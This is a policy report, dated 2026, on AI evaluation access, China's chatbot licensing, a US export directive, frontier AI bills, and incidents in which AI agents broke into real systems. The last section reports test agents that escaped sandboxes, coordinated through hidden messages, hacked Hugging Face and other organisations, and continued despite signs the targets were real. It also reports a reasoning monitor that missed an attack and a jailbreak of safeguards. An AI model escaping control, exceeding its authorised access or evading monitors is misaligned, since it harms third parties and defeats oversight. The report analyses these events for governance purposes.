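A second review covered the risk that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate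 just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published wording was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private version.

The terms of access determine how much of this reaches the public.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators see | Company's power over publication |
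|---|---|---|
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Extensive non-public data | Redact non-public information; METR may disclose that this happened |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Almost what Anthropic's own risk team sees | No veto, but narrow redactions |
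| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the third of these arrangements, which gives six METR staff company hardware and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower publishing rights. OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for its own program, which it described a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

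A company's formal powers don't predict very well how it will use them. Anthropic could have vetoed the misalignment review, yet the review, which was critical, came out with no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. The November assessment rested on far more evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, and given Anthropic's views on racing it may even be a safety reason, but the redactions leave readers little means of checking METR's conclusions.

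Reviews can still change what a company tells the public. After an earlier review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR cannot stop a release. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, therefore objects to Amodei's comparison between METR and bank supervisors, arguing that supervisors only have an effect when backed by serious government penalties. An evaluator without such penalties can embarrass a company, which may be enough for one that sells itself on safety but would probably have less effect on one that doesn't care about METR's opinion.

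### Which cases become public

All these stories are a biased sample. Suppose safety and revenue conflict in 100 decisions, and companies choose safety in 10. If they announce all 10, and outsiders learn of only 5 of the other 90, the public record will show companies choosing safety in 10 of 15 cases, or two-thirds, when the true rate is one in ten.

The bias can also run the other way. A company that shelves a risky product because of its safety framework may never announce it, whereas journalists readily report a broken promise. It is also easier to notice when a company breaks or drops an explicit promise. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment made headlines because the commitment had been clearly stated, while a developer that had never promised to pause got no such coverage.

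It is just as hard to know what a company would have done without its promise. Anthropic might have restricted Mythos even if it had never written a safety policy. The cases establish that companies sometimes restrain themselves voluntarily and sometimes withdraw a promise they find too burdensome, but not how often they do either.

### Promises as drafts of a law

Amodei argues that voluntary steps spread from one company to another. Anthropic asks job candidates who turn down other companies to tell those companies which Anthropic safety practice decided their choice. He says the companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". OpenAI announced embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did, which fits his account. But both companies had signed the White House accord on outside audits in September, so Anthropic's example may not have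 been the cause.

Some promises have become law. According to GovAI's analysis, company safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Legislators can more easily require a document that several companies already publish than invent one. Trying a rule voluntarily can also reveal practical problems before it applies to everyone, and Amodei presents Anthropic's recent steps as a first attempt at following the legislation he proposes. He suggests that the legislation include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. A company can reasonably support a stricter rule than it follows alone, because a law would slow its rivals as well.

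Since 2023, the EU and three American states have all legislated after companies made their pledges. This record doesn't support the strongest version of the fear that promises take the place of law by giving politicians a reason to wait. Congress has not passed a comparable law in that time, but it had other reasons, including the dispute over preemption. Amodei does not ask for voluntary measures instead of law, either. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as wanting any federal bill to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and as opposing liability protection for companies that merely comply.

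The evidence better supports a weaker version of the worry. The three state laws copied the less demanding parts of the promises, which companies were already willing to carry out, and left out the promise to stop. SB 53 had been in force for less than eight weeks when Anthropic removed its promise to pause, a change the law allows. Anthropic gave the lack of effective regulation as one of its reasons, and was waiting for legislators to require more.

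Amodei's proposal would close that gap by letting the government block releases, and even internal training, when the risk to the public is unacceptable. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but he doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgment calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

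## When governments decide which models may be released

China already has something close to a licensing system: since August 2023, companies have needed government approval before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. The United States has no such law, but in the summer of 2026 federal officials decided who could use some of the world's most capable models. They intervened in a handful of cases and kept most of their reasons private, whereas China publishes its tests and applies them to hundreds of services.

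### How a chatbot gets approved in China

In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" needs a security assessment and a filing. In practice, this covers almost any public chatbot. Research and purely internal use are exempt.

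The company first tests its training data and model against a technical standard, or pays someone else to do so. It then sends the CAC's provincial office the results, along with its test questions, list of blocked keywords, rules for labeling data and user agreement. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model with their own questions. If they are satisfied, they pass the application to the national CAC, which makes the final decision and publishes the service's name and filing number. An app that only calls a model someone else has filed can use a shorter local registration.

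Officials here can reject a "filing", and the service cannot lawfully open without their approval. In many countries the word would only mean telling the government about a product. An employee of one AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear, and that the whole process took months.

The standard itself is fairly precise. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", such as subverting state power or damaging the country's image, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services. A national standard based on this text took effect in November 2025. The main tests in the 2024 version are:

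| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test is sensible, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. Some of its questions are about China's political system and history, so a company can't just block every sensitive topic.

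These tests barely cover severe risks. Under the 2024 standard, companies are supposed to be careful with AI that may be able to deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for models that could help make malware or biological weapons. But none of the 31 risks is specifically about those dangers, and the standard sets no pass mark for them. The pass marks it does set would be too low for such dangers anyway, because a model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for insults or political mistakes, but even one complete set of instructions for making a pathogen could be too many.

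The CAC had listed 302 filed services by the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and the total passed 600 in 2025. These figures show that a government can run pre-release approval on a large scale without stopping companies from launching products. They are much weaker evidence that approval prevents catastrophes, because the CAC mostly checks what a chatbot says. The rules also apply to services, not to model weights themselves, so a developer that publishes its weights for download without running a public service in China can fall outside the filing requirement.

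### An order that denied creating a license

The American episode began with the executive order of June 2, 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

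Under the order, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Many summaries incorrectly say that the 30 days come before the model's public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another 30, the public would wait 60.

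The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That provision prevents officials from using the section as the legal basis for a license, but it does not rule out licenses under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed one under export control law.

### What the directive to Anthropic ordered

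The June 12 directive more or less barred foreigners from Anthropic's models, as some accounts say. Others say it took the models offline, but that was a result of Anthropic's compliance.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access; Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
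| June 26 | Commerce exempts listed organizations from the license for Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | Commerce withdraws the requirement for both models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 |

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that the government had not published the letter, but the press soon reported its main sentence. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This included "deemed exports", which are transfers of controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so Anthropic needed a license even to give its own foreign employees access.

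Anthropic turned both models off for everybody, although the letter did not order it to cut off Americans, because it had no way to check users' nationality in real time. The company received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says it had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the full shutdown the "net effect" of the order, which is fair, since officials gave the company no time to build a way to block only some users.

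Accounts of the government's reasons conflict less than they seem to. News Times says Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The letter named that danger because the law it relied on requires naming one, but it didn't set out the evidence.

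The evidence came from Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The partial exemption of June 26 looks most like ordinary licensing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which lifted the requirement for the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. For four days the government in effect kept a list of who could use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

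Lutnick ended the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define a breach and that it gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

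### Whether export law reaches a chatbot

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds two unusual steps in the directive. The directive treated the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier American controls on AI covered the weights. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

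The rule on military intelligence is also tied to particular countries, but Lutnick used it to require a license for every foreigner in the world, including Canadians. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the department's authority. The government withdrew the controls after 18 days, so a future administration could try the same thing without a clear court ruling on whether it is legal.

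### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited a release without a government directive. On June 26, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the government had seen the new models' capabilities and asked for a limited preview. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of partners and gave the government their names. The limit covered all three models in the family, including Luna, the cheapest.

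TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) cites a report that officials would approve customers case by case. The aim was reportedly to let intelligence agencies find potential threats before criminals and hostile governments got the models. OpenAI said it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which leaves unclear whether officials could reject anyone.

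Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's voluntary step with the order that Anthropic could not refuse, but the difference between them is small. OpenAI received its request two weeks after seeing a rival lose two models in an evening. A congressman later asked Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's voluntary path, S&P Global (2026) reported.

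OpenAI said it didn't want this process to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The company accepted the delay as the quickest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks.

### The framework finished in August

The agencies met their 60-day deadline. On August 3 an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House didn't publish it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

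There is a reasonable argument for classifying the tests. A published list of hacking tasks would show adversaries what American agencies worry about, and a developer could train its model to score just under the threshold. But this argument doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because a company could know who decides, how long the decision takes and how to contest it without learning any test questions.

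Secrecy also favors companies that have already seen the rules. Three large companies read a draft that their smaller competitors could not see, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Kapoor and Narayanan had worried that large companies would capture a licensing system. By September a coalition from the left and right was asking for the rules to be published.

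The framework's text was still not public on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He could not establish, among other things, which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The second question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

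### Whether the restrictions made anyone safer

The clearest result of the June directive is a new classifier, a smaller AI system that Anthropic trained to detect dangerous requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extremely strong.

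The fix probably prevented little harm. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the one demonstration of an exploit. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on June 12 could have used any of these models instead. Anthropic stood to benefit from this finding, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

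The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of those but also blocks 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 9,999 harmless ones, or about a hundred harmless requests for each malicious one. Anthropic reduces the disruption by passing blocked requests to an older model.

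The directive is harder to dismiss when seen as a precaution. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept hundreds of millions of users from using that ability. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a "universal jailbreak", which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. An official who heard on a Friday that researchers had got past the safeguards couldn't know whether they had found a small gap or a large one.

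That justifies a few days of caution better than it justifies 18. It also doesn't explain why the measure divided users by nationality. If Anthropic could have identified foreigners at once, an American criminal could have kept using the same bypass while a Canadian engineer at Anthropic lost access. A foreign intelligence service could presumably have used an American account. The measure reduced misuse mainly because Anthropic couldn't carry it out as written.

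The limits on GPT-5.6 are even harder to assess. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol identified bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. During the preview, partners could look for flaws in their own systems with a tool that most attackers lacked, but nobody has published how many flaws they fixed. The publicly demonstrated gain is one patched bypass and some extra time for defenders. The agencies may have classified evidence that would change this assessment, since Kessler said the government makes its own evaluations of frontier models.

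The lasting benefit may be the testing that Anthropic promised afterward. The company will give government partners earlier access to models that are more capable than existing ones in areas relevant to national security, let them test the safeguards too, and provide staff and computing power. Testers could then find a serious flaw before release. But Anthropic had already worked with American officials on testing for nearly two years, so only part of this arrangement is new, and a less drastic request might have produced that part.

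### The senators' objection and the case for speed

In a letter to the administration on August 3, five Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff and Mark Warner, objected that "even justifiable interventions can create broader harm" when the standards are opaque or unpredictable (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They accepted that officials may have been responding to real dangers. Developers may delay releases, hospitals and utilities may avoid building on American models, and customers may switch to Chinese models that the US government cannot turn off. The senators asked the administration to identify its criteria, its legal authority, the officials responsible and the means of appeal.

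Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had objected on June 18, sending Lutnick 12 questions that the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) published. They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the export control statute describes for emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. Unlike ordinary license applications, letters of this type don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

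The main argument for this kind of power is speed. Congress had passed no law for blocking a dangerous model, and a bypass can spread online in hours. Mayer Brown doubts the legal theory but thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis in what was publicly known about the models. A government that waited for a full rulemaking before acting on a real universal jailbreak would deserve more criticism than this one got.

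But an emergency power can be fast and still have rules. Congress could let officials suspend a model immediately, require them to give the developer their evidence within a few days, and end the suspension automatically unless a court or an agency panel extends it. Anthropic could then have shown the tests on weaker models to someone other than the officials who issued the order. Anthropic supports a power to block unsafe releases if the process is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

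Vague standards are a safety problem as well as unfair. A developer can build safeguards to meet a threshold it knows, but if it knows only that officials might act, it has more reason to stay on good terms with them. It may also hesitate to report a bypass if doing so could get its main product taken offline, though the Amazon case shows that others may report it first.

### Bills that would write the power into law

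Several proposals would replace this ad hoc process with a statute. Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, two of the House members who questioned Lutnick in June, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) says it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

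The July version of the bill would require developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks. It would have made the June episode easier to understand by giving officials and the public an auditor's account of Fable 5's developer, but it would not have given anyone a new power to stop the release. The later proposals differ mainly on that point.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | What it would take |
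|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | No new power to block | Audits and reports only |
| Senate draft, September | Federal government | The model is unsafe |
| Anthropic's draft, October | A court, at the government's request | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Trahan's revision, November | Federal government | The model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act, December | Federal government | Nothing: the model waits for approval |

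Politico made Anthropic's draft bill public on October 16. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would not require outside evaluators to have a license, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill in Congress. The blocking power that Amodei proposed six weeks later goes further, because it would leave the decision to an administrative process.

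The wording in the last column can determine whether a model is released while its risks are still uncertain. Government testers might, for example, see a one-in-ten chance that a new model could help someone shut down a power grid, and need two more months to be sure. The MONITOR Act would keep the model off the market while they work. Under Anthropic's draft, they would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, and a one-in-ten suspicion would probably not be enough. Under the Senate draft or Trahan's revision, the result depends on whether a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous already counts as "unsafe" or "dangerous".

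In the case of Fable 5, the government could hardly have proved an imminent catastrophe by citing a bypass that let the model do what older models did freely. A license might not have prevented the episode, because CAISI thought the original safeguards extremely strong and a licensing authority might well have approved the model on June 9. The Amazon researchers' report would then have raised the question of withdrawing the license, and a statute needs clear rules for that too.

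These proposals also change what evaluators do. Auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own rules, but a government that can block models needs people to test the models directly before release. The duty of care in the Senate draft would also require developers to take reasonable precautions, so a company could be at fault for careless testing even if officials had allowed the model's release.

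None of these proposals was law on December 6, 2026. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The MONITOR Act has about a month left, so its sponsor will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

### What would happen to state law

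Proposals for federal AI rules have included preemption of state law from the start. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Obernolte and Trahan that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act would set uniform national standards, which its sponsors' summary, quoted by Ripon Advance, presents as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Senate draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some of them, but the company later said the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei has since favored minimum federal standards.

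Companies reasonably complain that state rules differ. From January 2027, a developer will have to report the same incident to California by one deadline and to New York and Illinois by another. A single federal deadline would reduce paperwork without reducing safety if it were the shorter of the two.

How much protection people would lose if a federal law overrode state laws depends on what the federal law contains. If it included audits and a power to block releases, it would be stronger than anything the states have passed, and people would lose little. If it included only transparency duties, people in Illinois could lose the independent audits they were about to get.

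A gap could also open if Congress displaced the state laws on the day a bill was signed but gave developers a year to prepare for the federal duties. California would lose its incident reports for that year. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state rule in force until the federal rule that replaces it takes effect. A three-year limit on preemption gives some protection against a weak federal law, because the states could legislate again when the preemption expired. But three years is a long time in this field. Three years before the June directive, Anthropic had not yet published its first safety framework.

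## How three regimes handled the 2026 break-ins by AI agents

The federal controls of June 2026 covered who could use new models, but the worst AI incidents of that summer came from models that their developers were still testing, with no customers involved. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a common test of voluntary commitments, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, because all three applied to the same two companies in the same months.

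### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In spring 2026 OpenAI was training several research models and running them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep a model's actions away from the outside world. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages in an internal software service on May 12. On May 26 one of them reached the internet through that service. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident on July 5 did not realize what the messages meant. They therefore closed only the gaps they knew about and restarted the hacking tests, and by July 8 the agents were back online.

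The break-ins arose from a test in which a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. On July 9, one of them took over part of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then broke into one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Some agents refused to take part, and one noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but the group continued.

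The public learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion itself. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security team got an alert on July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

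In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype it had never meant to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, reproducing one of the attacks and copying some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began its review on July 23, examined 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization. On July 27, Anthropic notified, or tried to notify, its testing partner and the victims. It published its account on July 30. Neither of the two victims it had reached by then had noticed anything.

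The tests, built by an outside company called Irregular, were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding, so Claude could reach real systems without having to escape. Its instructions stated that the tests were offline. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public site where Python programmers get their packages. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

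Anthropic's first search missed a set of records, which it came across in August while collecting records for METR. These included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to think they were in a simulation. Its later assessment finds that they had plenty of evidence to the contrary and tended to interpret it in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. The damage also looks worse in the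 assessment, which reports that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July post had mentioned access to a database with several hundred rows.

### What voluntary disclosure achieved

Both companies published more than most companies do after a security failure. OpenAI followed its first post with two updates and, on August 26, a full technical report that included warnings it had missed. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published an independent investigation of the models' behavior. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 attack and signed an agreement that gives METR wide access to records and staff for at least eight weeks.

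The best argument for voluntary disclosure is that one company's admission led another to find its own failures. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Anthropic might not have searched its records that month, and its victims might still not know. But Anthropic searched by choice. It urged other developers to run similar searches, but the Seoul commitments don't require them to.

The companies also changed how they work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks escape attempts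 as they happen. It also describes rules for outside testers, such as checking that a task is solvable before giving it to a model, and telling the model not to use the internet instead of telling it there is none.

These are sensible fixes, and some were available beforehand. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the instructions and software that OpenAI puts around ChatGPT, which it found could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test.

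It is less clear that the models themselves are now safe in such tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behavior. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

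### Why SB 53 did not cover the break-in

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, but California said the hack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law requires a loss of control to be reported only if someone dies or is injured, and Hugging Face lost data and credentials. Another reportable category, a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, comes closer to describing the hack. But getting around a control is not quite the same as deceiving someone, and the state evidently did not read the category that broadly.

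State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted his original, stricter draft. On August 22, OpenAI also called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By August 22, OpenAI had already published most of what a wider reporting duty would have required, so it gave up little by supporting one.

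Newsom responded on September 18 with State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It gave a state agency until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, and it named four to consider:

- auditors based inside the laboratories of large developers
- independent verification of the safety frameworks and risk assessments that companies file
- a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- a definition of reportable incidents that includes loss of control of the kind seen that summer

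The third item resembles the shutdown requirement in the vetoed SB 1047. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of that bill. Newsom named experts to work on it five days later.

The order does not itself change any developer's duties. On November 17, Moses (2026) wrote in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that the recommendations were not yet public, and that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, about a year and a half after the break-in. The state's attorney general could already examine whether OpenAI followed its own safety framework during the tests, because a large developer that breaks its framework violates SB 53 no matter how little harm results.

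*Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), defends this kind of law. Policymakers risk writing bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose how they work, and government bodies check the claims. On this view, the law is a first step and should be judged partly by whether it leads to better rules. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives incident reports, but the argument is reasonable on its merits.

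SB 53 did poorly by that standard in the summer of 2026. The most informative AI incident to date did not trigger the law's main channel for evidence, and officials could learn about it from the same blog posts as everybody else. OpenAI may have mentioned the tests in the confidential summaries of internal risk that it must send the state, but the public cannot check. The Carnegie report accepts that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. If the legislature widens the law's definition of an incident because of these cases, the state will have learned something from the law, mostly from its failure to apply.

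### What the EU can do and what it has done

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were in force during the break-ins, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, after all of the known incidents. Since then the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and, at the most severe, restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal or recall. It can also fine a company, including for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

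Accounts disagree about when the Commission first used these powers. The best evidence comes from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who told Euractiv in late August that the Commission had done so that week (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). This fits the date of August 24 given by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

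On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". The Commission had not previously threatened a recall in public over specific incidents, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the break-ins. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews story.

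By late November the Commission had gone on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what each company had changed since, according to a Rapporteur report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor. Anthropic itself had got the number of incidents wrong in July, when it counted three instead of four.

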